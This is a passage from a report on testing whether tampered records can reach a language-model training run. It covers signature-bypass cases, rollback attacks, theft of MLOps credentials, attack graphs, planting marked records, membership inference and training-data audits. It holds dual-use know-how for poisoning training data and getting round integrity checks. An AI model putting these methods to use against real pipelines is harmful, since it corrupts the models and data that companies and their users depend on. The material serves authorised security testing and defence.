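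The decisive test is therefore to give the training job a dataset version it should reject. The agent does this with a practice version and a short practice job that uses the same code, settings and account as the real job.

| Test case | If the job accepts it | If the job refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned version | The job does not require a signature | It requires a signature, though perhaps anyone's would do |
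| Wrong signer | It checks that a signature is valid but not who made it | It accepts only approved signers, or at least not this one |
| Old but validly signed version | Someone could bring back records that the company has removed | It checks the version or its age as well as the signature |
| Moved version name | Whoever can move the name decides which signed version the job reads | It expects a particular digest or version, not just a name |
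| Bytes replaced between check and reading | The check does not cover the data that training uses | It checks the bytes it reads, or reads a copy that the agent could not change |

If the pipeline accepts the changed artifact, the loading step would not stop this kind of change. To support the reachability claim, the agent must also show that the actor in question can make the change. For example, a contractor cannot exploit the loading of unsigned versions if only the release job can publish them.

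A job that appears to refuse a version may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a wrong folder name. For comparison, the agent should first confirm that a correctly signed practice version loads, then change one thing at a time and find the reason for each refusal in the log. If the registry blocks an attempt to move a name, for example, the training job's check remains untested.

The agent should also interfere with the check, for instance by making the signing log unreachable. Kliukovkin argues that the program must refuse to start after any such error, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. His design also has a warning-only mode, which he intends for a limited transition period and says must not count as a security control. Any account that can switch the job to this mode can defeat the check, so the agent needs to find out who has that permission.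 Strict refusal lets anyone who can damage the files stop training, but Kliukovkin thinks the protection is worth that risk.

The signing service is still worth testing separately, because even a strict training job will load anything an attacker can get the release job to sign.

### Old versions and movable names

Suppose the company finds bad advice in version 9, removes it and publishes version 10. Version 9 still has a valid signature, so if someone later gets the training job to load it, the bad advice returns without any forgery. Kliukovkin points out that a policy based only on the signer's identity accepts every artifact ever signed under that identity. In TUF's terms, serving an older version is a rollback attack, and hiding the existence of a newer one is a freeze attack.

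TUF requires the client to remember the highest version number it has seen and refuse anything lower. It also gives the signed lists of current files an expiry date, so that a client notices when it stops receiving new ones. These rules suit software updates, where almost everyone wants the newest version, but they suit training less well because researchers often rerun an old version to reproduce a result. Kliukovkin proposes that the policy specify the expected model and version as well as the signer, but does not resolve the question of freshness.

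A version name is a pointer that the registry resolves to a set of files. If someone changes "version 12" to point to the files of version 9, a training job that requests version 12 receives validly signed but outdated data. Unauthorised changes are harder to notice for names such as "latest", which are supposed to point to different files over time.

The company can avoid both problems by putting the manifest's digest in the training job's settings. The job then accepts only that exact set of files, whatever the registry returns. The signature is still useful when someone chooses which digest to put there. But anyone who can edit the settings can now choose the data, so the agent has to test that permission too. A successful rollback puts a tampered sample into a batch only if the old version contains one. Otherwise the test shows a weakness in version control but doesn't prove that a tampered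 sample can reach a batch.

### Bytes replaced between checking and reading

A job can check the right files and then train on different ones. Kliukovkin acknowledges that his design has this weakness. The design checks the files once at startup and leaves them where other programs in the same group of containers may be able to change them. If the main program restarts, it rereads the files without another check. A training job that runs for days and restarts after crashes would leave more time for someone to replace them.

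To test for a gap between the check and the read, the harness can pause the practice job just after the check succeeds, let the agent replace a file, and then resume the job. If the job reads the replacement, the gap exists. Because the pause makes the replacement easy, the test does not show how often someone could replace a file without it. The length of the gap gives some indication. For example, a job that checks its files on Monday and reads the last one on Thursday leaves three days to replace that file.

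Checking the data during the read closes most of the gap and can add little time. Kliukovkin measured how long it took to compute digests for 140 gigabytes of model-sized files. Computing them during the download added less than 0.1% to the total time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added 53.4%. The download ran at only about 63 megabytes a second, so the processor could easily compute the digests as the data arrived. The check might add more time on a training cluster with much faster storage.

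Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry for that situation. It computes the digests on the graphics processors that do the training, and it was up to 180 times as fast for datasets as their baseline on an ordinary processor. They tested it on one small image dataset and one text dataset. Training jobs usually shuffle their records, so Sentry uses a digest that does not depend on the order in which they arrive:

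D = (h(r₁) + h(r₂) + … + h(rₙ)) mod q

Here h(rᵢ) is the digest of record i, and "mod q" keeps the total within a fixed size. The program adds the digests from each batch to a running total as the batch loads, then compares the final total with the one the data provider signed.

The job can make the comparison only after the last batch, when the model has already learned from any tampered sample. The company could then discard the model, but the reachability claim would still be true. A job that stops after 90% of its files never computes the complete digest, so it can't make the comparison. Signing a separate digest for each small group of records would let the job check a group before using it, but would require a longer manifest and limit how freely the job could shuffle records.

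Gan and Ghodsi describe an image's digest as a hash of its pixel values and list the label as a separate part of the record. If the hash leaves out the label, someone could change "truck" to "car" without changing the digest. An agent can test this by changing only one label in a signed practice version of the dataset.

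## Training secrets and attack paths

The permissions and signatures described so far protect a dataset version only if nobody can impersonate the release job. Anyone who gets the job's key can do so, and training systems leave keys, passwords and tokens in many places.

### Where training secrets turn up

Data scientists often write training code in notebooks, documents that combine code, notes and results. If someone types a password into a notebook so that the code can fetch data, everyone who opens the notebook can read the password. Passwords also end up in job definitions, the files that tell a platform which program to run and under which account. The platform usually passes these settings to the job as environment variables, named values that any program in the job can read. According to Hawkins, environment variables on training machines often include credentials for other training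 systems and company data stores.

If a job prints its settings when it starts, any secrets among them end up in a log, which more people may be able to read. Sometimes the platform itself exposes secrets. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, mention a flaw in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning that recorded credentials in readable text. Build systems, which package code and container images, need secrets to publish what they build, so someone who can edit a build script may be able to use those secrets without seeing them.

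Programs running on a cloud machine can also request temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address. *LMDG* (2025), a paper on detecting intruders as they move through a network, cites an attack in which the intruder broke into a database server and then used this service to get into other cloud resources. The agent has to check whether a program that handles untrusted data can reach the service, because searching files for passwords would not reveal this risk.

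### Testing a secret safely

Suppose the agent finds a token in a shared notebook at the router company. The harness keeps the token, gives the model a placeholder, and allows four steps:

1. Identify the owner. Many services will report which account a credential belongs to without changing anything. If the authorisation doesn't cover that account, the agent stops and reports the token.
2. List the permissions. The agent reads the account's policies and roles, using a separate auditor's account if necessary, and works out what the token's holder could change.
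3. Confirm one harmless action. The agent picks the permission that matters most for training data and, with approval, uses it once on a test file.
4. Report the token for rotation, which means issuing a new secret and cancelling the old one.

The company needs to know who owns the token before rotating it, because cancelling a token that the nightly filter uses would stop the filter. Deleting the token from the notebook is not enough, since older saved versions and colleagues' copies may still contain it. After the rotation, the agent tries the old token again to confirm that the service refuses it. Some keys remain valid until someone cancels them. Hawkins and Thompson warn, for example, that keys for the machine-learning platform BigML have no expiry date.

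Finding a secret, such as an access token, is weaker evidence than showing what it permits. The token may have expired, belong to a test system or work only from the office network. Even a working token may be read-only. OpenAI's agents took 136 keys from Hugging Face, for instance, but we can't tell from that number how many systems they could have changed. A confirmed write to the pipeline is much better evidence, because it shows where a tampered sample could enter.

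The company should still rotate an exposed token whose permissions nobody has confirmed. Rotation costs little, and the agent may have overlooked a permission.

### IBM's two studies

Hawkins and Thompson work for X-Force Red, IBM's team of attack testers. When they published their study, they wrote that public research had not yet covered the use of stolen credentials to attack machine-learning platforms. Hawkins followed it with *Becoming the trainer*, which describes attacks he and his team carried out for clients.

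| Study | Platform | Starting access | Action shown | Effect on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and Thompson | Azure Machine Learning | Data scientist's token, from phishing | Copy models | None |
| Hawkins and Thompson | BigML | Key from a public code repository | Copy private datasets | Read only |
| Hawkins and Thompson | Google Vertex AI | Engineer's token, from a workstation | Copy models | None |
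| Hawkins | MLflow | Data scientist's Azure credentials | Find the MLflow password in a notebook, then copy models | None |
| Hawkins | Amazon SageMaker | Code repository token, from a file share | Change training code, which then runs on a training machine | None shown, but the code could alter batches |
| Hawkins | Amazon SageMaker | Key with full SageMaker rights | Run code when a notebook machine starts | None shown, but data may be within reach |
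| Hawkins | Amazon SageMaker | Key that can only read | Copy models | None |
| Hawkins | Amazon SageMaker | Key that can also write to storage | Replace a finished model | None shown, but datasets may be within reach |
| Hawkins | Azure Machine Learning | Data scientist's token, from phishing | Replace a finished model | None |

None of these actions edits a training dataset. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites Hawkins and Thompson for training-data poisoning. Hawkins and Thompson say their accompanying white paper demonstrates the attack, but their article only defines it and shows datasets and models being copied. In slides from 2025, Hawkins lists the functions of MLOKit, the tool that automates the team's attacks. They include stealing training data and replacing models, but not editing a dataset. Hawkins also uses "model poisoning" to mean putting code into a saved model file, which does not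 change the training data.

Replacing the SageMaker model is more relevant to the reachability claim than it first appears. Hawkins says the attack requires full access to S3, Amazon's storage service. Unless another rule denies access, that permission covers every bucket in the account, so an attacker with the same key could probably also edit a dataset stored there. Hawkins doesn't report trying this, but an agent could test it on a practice dataset.

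Both studies assume that the attacker already has valid credentials, so they are good evidence of what a data scientist's token may permit, but not of how easily a stranger could steal one. Hawkins lists the minimum permissions for the last three SageMaker attacks in the table, so other companies can check whether any of their accounts have them.

Most of the proposed defences limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. Hawkins and Thompson recommend multi-factor authentication and frequent key rotation for BigML, network isolation and role-based access for Azure, and minimal permissions for service accounts on Vertex AI. Hawkins adds that companies should protect data scientists' accounts as carefully as those of database administrators, keep passwords out of notebooks, and restrict access to the storage behind a model registry.

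Hawkins also supplies log searches that flag suspicious sequences, such as an account that lists models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours. The searches for SageMaker cover models and notebook machines but not edits to datasets. Such edits may be harder to detect anyway, because some accounts legitimately change datasets every day.

### An attack graph of the example pipeline

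An attack graph shows how separate permissions combine. Its nodes are identities and resources, including secrets, and its edges are permitted actions. Each edge points from something a person controls or can use to what the action gives them. An attack path is a sequence of edges from a starting position to a target action, here writing to a dataset version.

Suppose the router company has a data scientist who can read dataset versions and run experiments, but cannot publish a version or change the main training job. The agent reports two minor findings:

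- A shared notebook contains a code token, which gives access to the company's code repository. The company rates this as low risk because only staff can open the notebook.
- The token belongs to the filter, which uses it to download its own code, but the token also allows changes to the release script, the program that the release job runs on Fridays. The company rates this as low risk because it believes that only the filter has the token.

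The graph has eight nodes and seven edges:

| Edge | From | To | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data scientist | Shared notebook | Open it |
| 2 | Shared notebook | Code token | Copy it |
| 3 | Filter's account | Code token | Read it from an environment variable |
| 4 | Code token | Release script | Change it |
| 5 | Release script | Release job's account | Run under this account |
| 6 | Release job's account | Version 13 | Publish it |
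| 7 | Data engineer | Version 13 | Edit its files |

The data scientist can reach version 13 through edges 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The filter's account can reach it through edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the data engineer through edge 7 alone. A record that the data scientist adds through the release script avoids the filter and the random selection, so only the loading stage remains. The release job would still give the version a valid signature.

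If the company removes the token from the notebook and no other copy exists, edge 2 and the data scientist's path disappear. The filter's path remains, so someone who takes over the filter could still change the version. If the company instead gives the filter a token that can only read code, edge 4 and both paths disappear, leaving only the data engineer's path, which the company intended. Removing edge 5 or 6 would also block both paths, but the release job would stop working.

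On a larger graph, a program can look for such shared steps. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) used betweenness centrality, which is high for nodes on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. In a synthetic corporate network of 48 nodes, this measure identified two steps as the best places to break attack paths. A separate score raised the severity of findings that lead to the attacker's goal. But it rated all five findings in the published results as critical, so an owner could not use the severity labels alone to decide what to fix first.

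Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, assign each edge a probability of success and define risk by the attacker's best path:

R = max over all paths of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Suppose the notebook's copy of the token still works with probability 0.8, a change to the release script goes unnoticed until Friday with probability 0.5, and every other step is certain. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the data scientist, 0.5 for someone who controls the filter, and 1 for the data engineer. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. A single figure for the whole company would be 1, because the formula takes the highest value, and it would still be 1 after the company fixed the token. The company therefore has to calculate the risk separately for each starting position.

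### What testing agents may add

An agent can try far more combinations than a person has time for. Fifty minor findings form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, most of which don't combine into an attack. In a commentary for SC Media, David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues that an agent can feasibly find the ones that do. He advises starting from the action that would cause harm, such as a write, and working backward through the controls that should prevent it. At the router company, the agent would start with version 13 and check what can change it, then what can change the release job, and so on.

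Agents can also follow credentials from one system to another. A scanner that checks only Azure's permissions would miss that a password in an Azure notebook opens an MLflow server, which is how Hawkins got in. An agent can read the notebook, recognise what the password is for and, if the server is in scope, try it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes systems that use language models to build attack graphs from unstructured text. An agent could similarly add edges to the graph after reading a company's internal documentation.

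These edges need confirmation because errors accumulate along a path. If each edge has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, a path of five edges has a 77% chance of being correct. At the router company, the agent could, with approval, confirm edge 4 by adding a comment to the release script and then removing it.

The language model is probably not the best tool for analysing the finished graph. Malacaria and Zhang gave four models seven attack graphs and asked them to choose security measures within a budget. The models came close to the best choice on four graphs but fell clearly short on the more complex ones, although the largest had only 30 nodes. A purpose-built program typically solves such problems on 20,000-node graphs in under four minutes. The models also rated a poor choice much more favourably if it was labelled "optimal". This evidence is indirect, because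 choosing defences is a different task from finding paths.

One solution is to keep the graph in a database outside the model. In dos Santos's proposed design, an ordinary coding agent stores each finding and credential as a node, and a database query returns the path. For one question, the answer took about 54 tokens, while rereading the whole graph took roughly 3,500. Lin and colleagues observed that ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on. The design might help with this because the database could list what each finding makes possible. But dos Santos wrote the graph by hand and took each measurement once, so the results don't show whether an agent would record the right edges from real test output.

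### What the graph misses

A graph built from permissions contains no edges for unknown software flaws. For example, CVAT had a flaw that let staff users make themselves superusers, and a graph built before anyone reported it would not have included that path. A tester can partly compensate by assuming that an attacker has already taken over a given program and asking what the attacker could do next.

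Lists of permissions do not show all access. Two colleagues may share a password, or a supplier's support team may have an account that the company has forgotten. If part of the pipeline runs on another company's systems, the agent may not be able to see who has access there.

The graph may include paths that a required human approval would block. If a colleague must approve every change to the release script, the code token alone is not enough to complete edge 4. But if the colleague approves everything without reading it, the path still works. To check this, the agent can submit a harmless change that a careful reviewer should question, provided someone in charge has agreed to the test. The graph may also lack access that people create, for instance when an administrator grants a permission to anyone who asks.

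Other access exists only while a job runs. The release job may receive temporary credentials on Friday that expire an hour after it finishes, so an agent that examines the system on Tuesday will not find them. Ignoring timing can also create false paths. If those credentials appear in a log that staff can read only on Saturday, the graph will connect the log to version 13 even though the credentials have expired by then. The agent therefore needs to record when each edge exists and examine the pipeline while its jobs are running. The graph that dos Santos describes doesn't yet record times.

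### Why the starting position matters

Each starting position tests a different claim about what an attacker can reach. The table shows how far an attacker would get from each position in the example pipeline. The contractor's result depends on the annotation tool's exposed key and leftover permission from the earlier test.

| Starting position | Access at the start | Furthest point reached | Stages that remain |
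|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A forum account | Raw folder, through permitted posts | No tampering shown |
| Contractor | An annotation account | Clean folder | Selection and loading |
| Data scientist | Notebooks and read access to data | Version 13 | Loading |
| Compromised worker | The filter's service account | Version 13 | Loading |

An outsider may still find a way in that the graph doesn't show. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by the security firm Praetorian, describes a test that began with a free trial account on a machine-learning platform, which anyone could register. The platform let customers deploy their own models, so the testers deployed one that ran code of their choosing. This let them reach the provider's internal services and databases. Praetorian doesn't report changing any training data, so the case shows how an outsider can get inside a provider's network, but not that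 a tampered sample could reach training from there.

Starting from a compromised worker leaves out the question of how the attacker got that far. For an outsider who attacks through the worker, the two parts combine as follows:

P(outsider reaches training through the worker) = P(outsider takes over the worker) × P(reach, given control of the worker)

The test provides evidence only about the last term. This is still useful, because the company can limit the damage without knowing how likely someone is to find an unknown flaw in the worker, which is hard to estimate.

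Some results carry over between starting positions. A contractor can do anything an outsider can, so a path that works for an outsider also works for a contractor. If a thorough test finds no path from a contractor's account, an outsider probably has none of the paths the test covered either. Results don't carry over between the contractor and the compromised worker, because the contractor can log in to the annotation tool, while the worker runs inside the company's network and holds different secrets.

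Readers cannot interpret a finding unless the report states the agent's starting position. The finding that a tampered record can enter version 13 describes normal access if the agent started with the data engineer's account, a serious weakness if it started with the data scientist's, and an emergency if it started with only a forum account. The report should give the account the agent started with, its permissions and network location, and any secrets the agent received at the start or found during the test.

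## Following a marked record into training

An attack graph can show that someone with the collector's key has a route into the router company's training data, and an agent can confirm each edge of that route separately, but a record sent along it might still not reach the training data. The most direct test is to plant a harmless record at the start of the route, let the pipeline run as usual and see how far the record gets.

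### Planting, finding and removing the record

A marked record has to be harmless and easy to recognise. At the router company, the agent could use the collector's key to save a forum exchange about the "Tarnwick 40", a router that doesn't exist. One customer asks what colour its power light is, and another answers that it is green. Nobody will ask the finished assistant about this product, so the record should do no harm even if a training job reads it. Before the agent saves the record, the harness searches the existing data to make sure the name isn't already there.

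The marker also has to survive ordinary processing. A random forty-character code would be easy to find, but a spam filter might drop the record because of it. An invented name is less likely to be filtered out because it looks like any other product name. The training job will turn the text into tokens and may pack several documents into one block, so the harness has to match the name as it appears after those steps.

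A separate program then looks for the record after each stage:

| Stage | Evidence that settles it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Write | An entry in the storage log under the collector's account, and the same text when the program reads the file back | A success message to the agent |
| Acceptance | The record in the filter's output, or a log entry that gives the reason for dropping it | A filter job that finished without errors |
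| Selection | A file in the version's manifest that contains the record | The record's presence in the clean folder on Friday |
| Loading | A log of the batches the job read, with a digest of each record | Settings that name the right version |

A manifest lists files, not records, so the program has to open the file, check its digest and find the exchange in it. A log of every filter and transformation helps most in checking whether the pipeline accepted the record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such a log for investigations after an incident, and a tester can also use it to find out why a marked record disappeared.

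The batch log is the piece most likely to be missing, because a training program may log its speed and errors but not which records it read. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did more than most companies would need to. They inserted 7,814 documents into a training run of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. A seed fixes the order of that model's data, so they could plan where each document would go. They checked every inserted block against a frozen manifest, and an independent audit after training checked the order and placement. Filtering or displacement still affected a few documents, so a planned position is weaker evidence than a log of what the job read.

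The test also needs a comparison record. A test customer can post a similar exchange about another invented router on the public forum, where the collector will pick it up as usual. If the customer's record reaches training and the agent's does not, something in the pipeline treats them differently. If neither record does, the filter may drop posts about unknown products, and the company has learned little about what a thief could do.

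Removing the record takes longer than planting it because the harness has to delete it from the raw folder, the annotation tool, the clean folder and every dataset version, along with the old copies that versioned storage keeps. The harness cannot edit a version in write-once storage, so the company should use a practice version or be ready to withdraw the real one. Deleting files does not change a model that has already trained on the record, but the effect of one harmless record is small. In the OLMo experiment, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average.

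### Harmless markers and known-bad samples

Banerjee and Aarne propose planting records for a different purpose, to test a developer's filters. In "canary testing", as they call it, the developer plants malicious samples that the filters should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have compromised the filters. Banerjee and Aarne consider attackers who replace a filter with a less accurate one and attackers who interfere with a filter's development, for instance by corrupting its training data.

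A reachability test uses harmless records because it checks whether a record can reach training, not whether the filter catches harmful content. If the Tarnwick exchange appears in a batch, someone with the collector's key can make an unauthorised change that reaches training. Harmful advice might still have been blocked, since a filter for harmful content wouldn't be expected to remove a mention of a green light. A blocked marker doesn't show that the path is closed. The filter may have dropped the exchange for being too short, and a thief who imitates real posts more carefully might get past the filter.

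A known-bad sample that gets through the filter may mean that someone has tampered with the filter, or that the filter was never able to catch it. The company can tell these apart by running the same samples regularly. If the filter caught a sample in March and misses it in April, something has changed. But an attacker who knows the samples can install a filter that still catches only those, so the company should keep them secret and replace them from time to time.

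Sending a harmless record and a known-harmful one by the same route helps test the filter. If only the harmless record passes, the route works and the filter is reacting to content. If both pass, the filter may not be running on that route. But once the harmful record gets through, the clean folder contains poisoned data. The harness should hold back the release job until it has removed that record, or the company should run this part of the test on a copy of the filter.

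### How many records to plant

A single marked record can fail to arrive by chance. If each record independently survives all the stages with probability q, the probability that at least one of k records survives is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose the release job took only one clean record in fifty instead of half, and every other stage let the record through. Then q is 0.02, and the tester has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 50 marked records. In the other 36% of cases, the tester sees none even though the path is open. The tester would need 149 marked records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

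| Chance that each record survives | Chance that at least one of 50 survives | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

These figures can be far too high if the pipeline removes duplicates. The router company's filter does this before the release job makes its random choice. If the agent plants 50 copies of the same exchange with only the product name changed, a filter that detects near-duplicates may keep just one. The chance that the job picks a marked record then falls from 64% to 2%. With five different exchanges in ten copies each, it is about 10%. In the formula, k should count only the marked records left after deduplication.

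The agent can easily write 149 different exchanges, but texts from one language model often resemble each other. The harness should therefore run the company's own deduplication program on them first and count what is left. When tampering edits an existing record, the altered record may look like a duplicate of an older copy of the original. Whether the tampered text survives then depends on which copy the filter keeps. If the reachability claim covers edits as well as additions, the test should plant both.

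The company can often avoid planting so many marked records. It already knows how the release job selects records, so it doesn't need to estimate the probability of selection through repeated trials. It can force one marked record into a practice version, test whether the training job loads it, and multiply the result by the known selection rate. This works when selection is purely random. If the release job is more likely to select records with a high quality score, the tester has to find out what score a marked record would get.

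The formula gives the chance that a single record reaches training. An attacker who needs a few hundred poisoned documents to get through has a much harder task than one who needs a single record. If each document has a 2% chance, getting 250 through would take about 12,500 attempts.

### The real pipeline or a replica

For attacks on the learning process, Banerjee and Aarne prefer testing on replica pipelines, despite doubts about how realistic they are, because an attack on a real run could waste millions of dollars of computing. In their plan, the attackers begin with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then lose these advantages round by round. The aim is to find the weakest set of defences that still stops an attack. They say they are unsure how to run such an exercise for poison in the first, largest stage of training, since the poison would have to survive everything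 the developer does to the model afterwards. A reachability test avoids that difficulty because it follows a record only as far as the training batch.

The argument for testing on a replica of the pipeline is weaker when the marked record is harmless, such as one about the colour of a light. One such record will not ruin a training run. A replica built from the pipeline's written definitions would also lack the leftover permissions that the test is meant to find.

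It is probably best to send the marked record through the real storage, filtering and release stages, which take few resources to run and are fairly easy to undo, and then use a practice job to load the version that the real release job made. If the company can't allow any test on production, it should compare the replica with the production system before relying on the result. It can export both lists of permissions, compare the digests of the container images and check the job settings line by line. If a path depends on a permission found only in the replica, the test hasn't shown that the path works in the real pipeline.

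### Stopping before the weights change

In each training step, the job loads a batch, computes how badly the model predicts it, calculates how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The reachability claim is true once a tampered sample is loaded into a batch. The practice job can therefore run the real loading code under the real account and settings, log the digest of every record it loads, and stop before computing anything with the model.

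This makes the test much cheaper, because loading data doesn't require the expensive processors that do the training. If a seed fixes the order of the data, the harness can calculate when the marked record will load and start the loader just before that point. Otherwise the loader has to read through the whole version, which is practical for a forum but slow for trillions of tokens.

Some jobs select data based on the model's performance, for example by repeating records on which it does poorly. A practice run that never updates the model's weights will select different records, so a record missing from it might still appear in the real run. Reinforcement learning is even harder to test this way, because the model's own answers become part of the training data. For these jobs, the company may have to allow a short run with real updates on a copy of the model, then delete the copy.

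### Looking for the record in the trained model

If nobody logged the batches during a training run, the model may be the only thing left to examine afterward. Membership inference tries to determine from a model whether a particular document was in its training data. The simplest methods check how well the model predicts the document. This mostly measures how predictable the text is, so stronger methods compare the model's predictions with those of reference models that were not trained on the document.

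*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest such attacks to models of up to a billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack can work, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data, so random guessing gives 0.5.

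Banaei and colleagues gave the method nearly ideal conditions. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The Allen Institute for AI had already published a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions. The researchers could therefore measure how much more likely each document had become:

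gain = average log-probability per token in their model − the same average in the published model

Among 4,832 pairs whose inserted document appeared only once in training, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of cases. The effect is clear on average but rarely identifies a single document. The AUC was 0.767, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents caught only 3.8% of inserted documents. Without a reference model, the methods did little better than guessing.

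So a company that plants one marked record and finds no trace of it in the model has learned almost nothing. A positive result can also mislead. If only 0.2% of the documents examined were in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged at that threshold would be false alarms.

Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were much easier to identify than scientific papers. With a threshold set for that kind of text, the method caught 52% of them at the same rate of false alarms. Forum threads about routers are probably closer to these posts than to papers, which would help the router company. But the 52% result depended on the near-identical reference model, so the company would have to train its model twice.

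Groups of records give stronger evidence than single records. With the ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was trained on the same data in another order, and 87 when the reference was the model before this stage of training. A company could design its test this way by writing pairs of similar exchanges and planting one from each pair, chosen at random.

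The unplanted partners are essential. Training on scientific papers had made the model better at predicting other papers it had never read. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unread papers with StackExchange posts, the test falsely identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

Planting more copies also makes detection more likely. For scientific papers, the detection rate at 1% false alarms rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though the rates for repeated copies come from only about 100 pairs each. A pipeline that removes duplicates would remove this advantage. The effect of early documents fades as training continues but is stronger initially, so timing matters less than one might expect. After the later training that turned the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. These results come from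 one fairly small model and one stage of its training, so the figures may differ for larger models.

### Canaries and radioactive data

A dataset owner can prepare for such a test by planting a dataset canary, an invented string that appears nowhere else and should leave a clearer trace. After training, the owner compares the model's probability for the canary with its probabilities for, say, 999 similar strings that nobody planted. The canary would have the highest probability by luck only one time in 1,000.

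Random strings may be a poor choice, however. Banaei and colleagues also inserted artificial documents, including shuffled text and random tokens. The average effect was more than twice as large as for real documents, but scores for some of these texts varied so much between training runs that the AUC was only 0.645. A filter is also more likely to drop a random string than an ordinary forum post.

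Radioactive data spreads a faint mark over many records instead. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues introduced the idea in *Radioactive data* (2020), making changes to images that were too small to see but left a statistical mark on any model trained on them. With 1% of the training images marked, they could detect the use of the data with a p-value below 0.0001, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. As *Mendata* (2023) explains, the owner chooses a direction for each class of image, moves the marked images slightly in that direction, and tests whether the trained model lines up with it more closely than expected by chance. *Mendata* is designed to process the images so that this test fails, so the absence of a mark does not prove that nobody used the data.

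In text, the mark is usually a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of this preference. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) defines a dataset as α-radioactive for a test if the test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that the model did not train on that dataset.

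The owner doesn't always need access to the model's weights. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that asks the model the dataset's own questions and scores the answers with the secret key. It counts only words where the choice was uncertain, because the preference is clearest there. If the model never trained on the dataset, the average score should be one half. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that a tester has to leave out repeated phrases, since a model may copy a watermarked phrase from its prompt without having trained on it.

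These tests suit an owner who suspects that another company has taken an entire dataset. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) finds that detection depends mainly on how much of the training data carries the watermark and how much of the watermarked text the other company used. Fifty marked records in a dataset of millions would be far below the 1% that Sablayrolles and colleagues marked. Even a clear result from the model cannot show how a record got into the training data, or that a contractor, rather than the data engineer, was able to put it there.

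### Proving which data a job used

A batch log is more direct evidence, but it is only as trustworthy as the program that writes it. Someone who controls the training image can make the job read a tampered sample and leave it out of the log. Checking from outside is difficult because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed digest to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne point out that saving the weights, calculations and data for every step would probably take too much storage.

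Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem as "Proof-of-Training-Data". A trainer has to convince a verifier that a given dataset produced a given set of weights. The trainer hands over the data in order, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier can then start from one checkpoint, retrain the next segment and compare the result with the checkpoint that the trainer reported:

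error = ‖V − B‖ / ½(‖V − A‖ + ‖B − A‖)

A is the starting checkpoint, B the reported result and V the verifier's own result. The bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. V and B will rarely match exactly because of small differences between machines, but the error should be small if the trainer used the stated data.

Retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs less. They found that models briefly memorise the data they have just been trained on. A checkpoint should therefore predict the segment immediately before it unusually well, and the verifier can check this with 1% of the data. Together with their other new test, this adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training. They also derive the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order, from the digests of all the records.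 Changing one bit of one record changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and data order, so a trainer can't easily substitute another dataset afterwards.

The method is weakest at detecting added data. The memorisation test can't detect a document that the verifier doesn't know about. Retraining can, and it did when the researchers added 5% of material from another source, about 25 million tokens, to one segment. But the few hundred documents that can plant a backdoor would make up only about 0.09% of that segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

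*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses that gap by recording every training step. The program hashes each batch, takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and links the entries in a signed chain. It also replays a random sample of updates, about 1% in the main experiments. Because the chain covers every batch, a verifier with access to the training data can check a claim that the job read a particular record or a claim that it did not. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, split across two processors, took at most 19% longer with the system running. They report that the system performs best in split setups like this, where the processors spend much of their time exchanging data.

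The survival formula applies to the replays too. If a dishonest trainer slips undeclared text into a single update, replaying 1% of the updates catches it 1% of the time. If 250 different updates contain such text, the chance of catching at least one is about 92%. The practical version of the system also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter this program, which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine.

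Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. That company seals a record of every step before it learns which steps the auditor will check. If k of N steps would fail the check and the auditor picks s different steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P(detect) = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor catches one bad step 5% of the time, five bad steps 23% of the time and ten bad steps 41% of the time.

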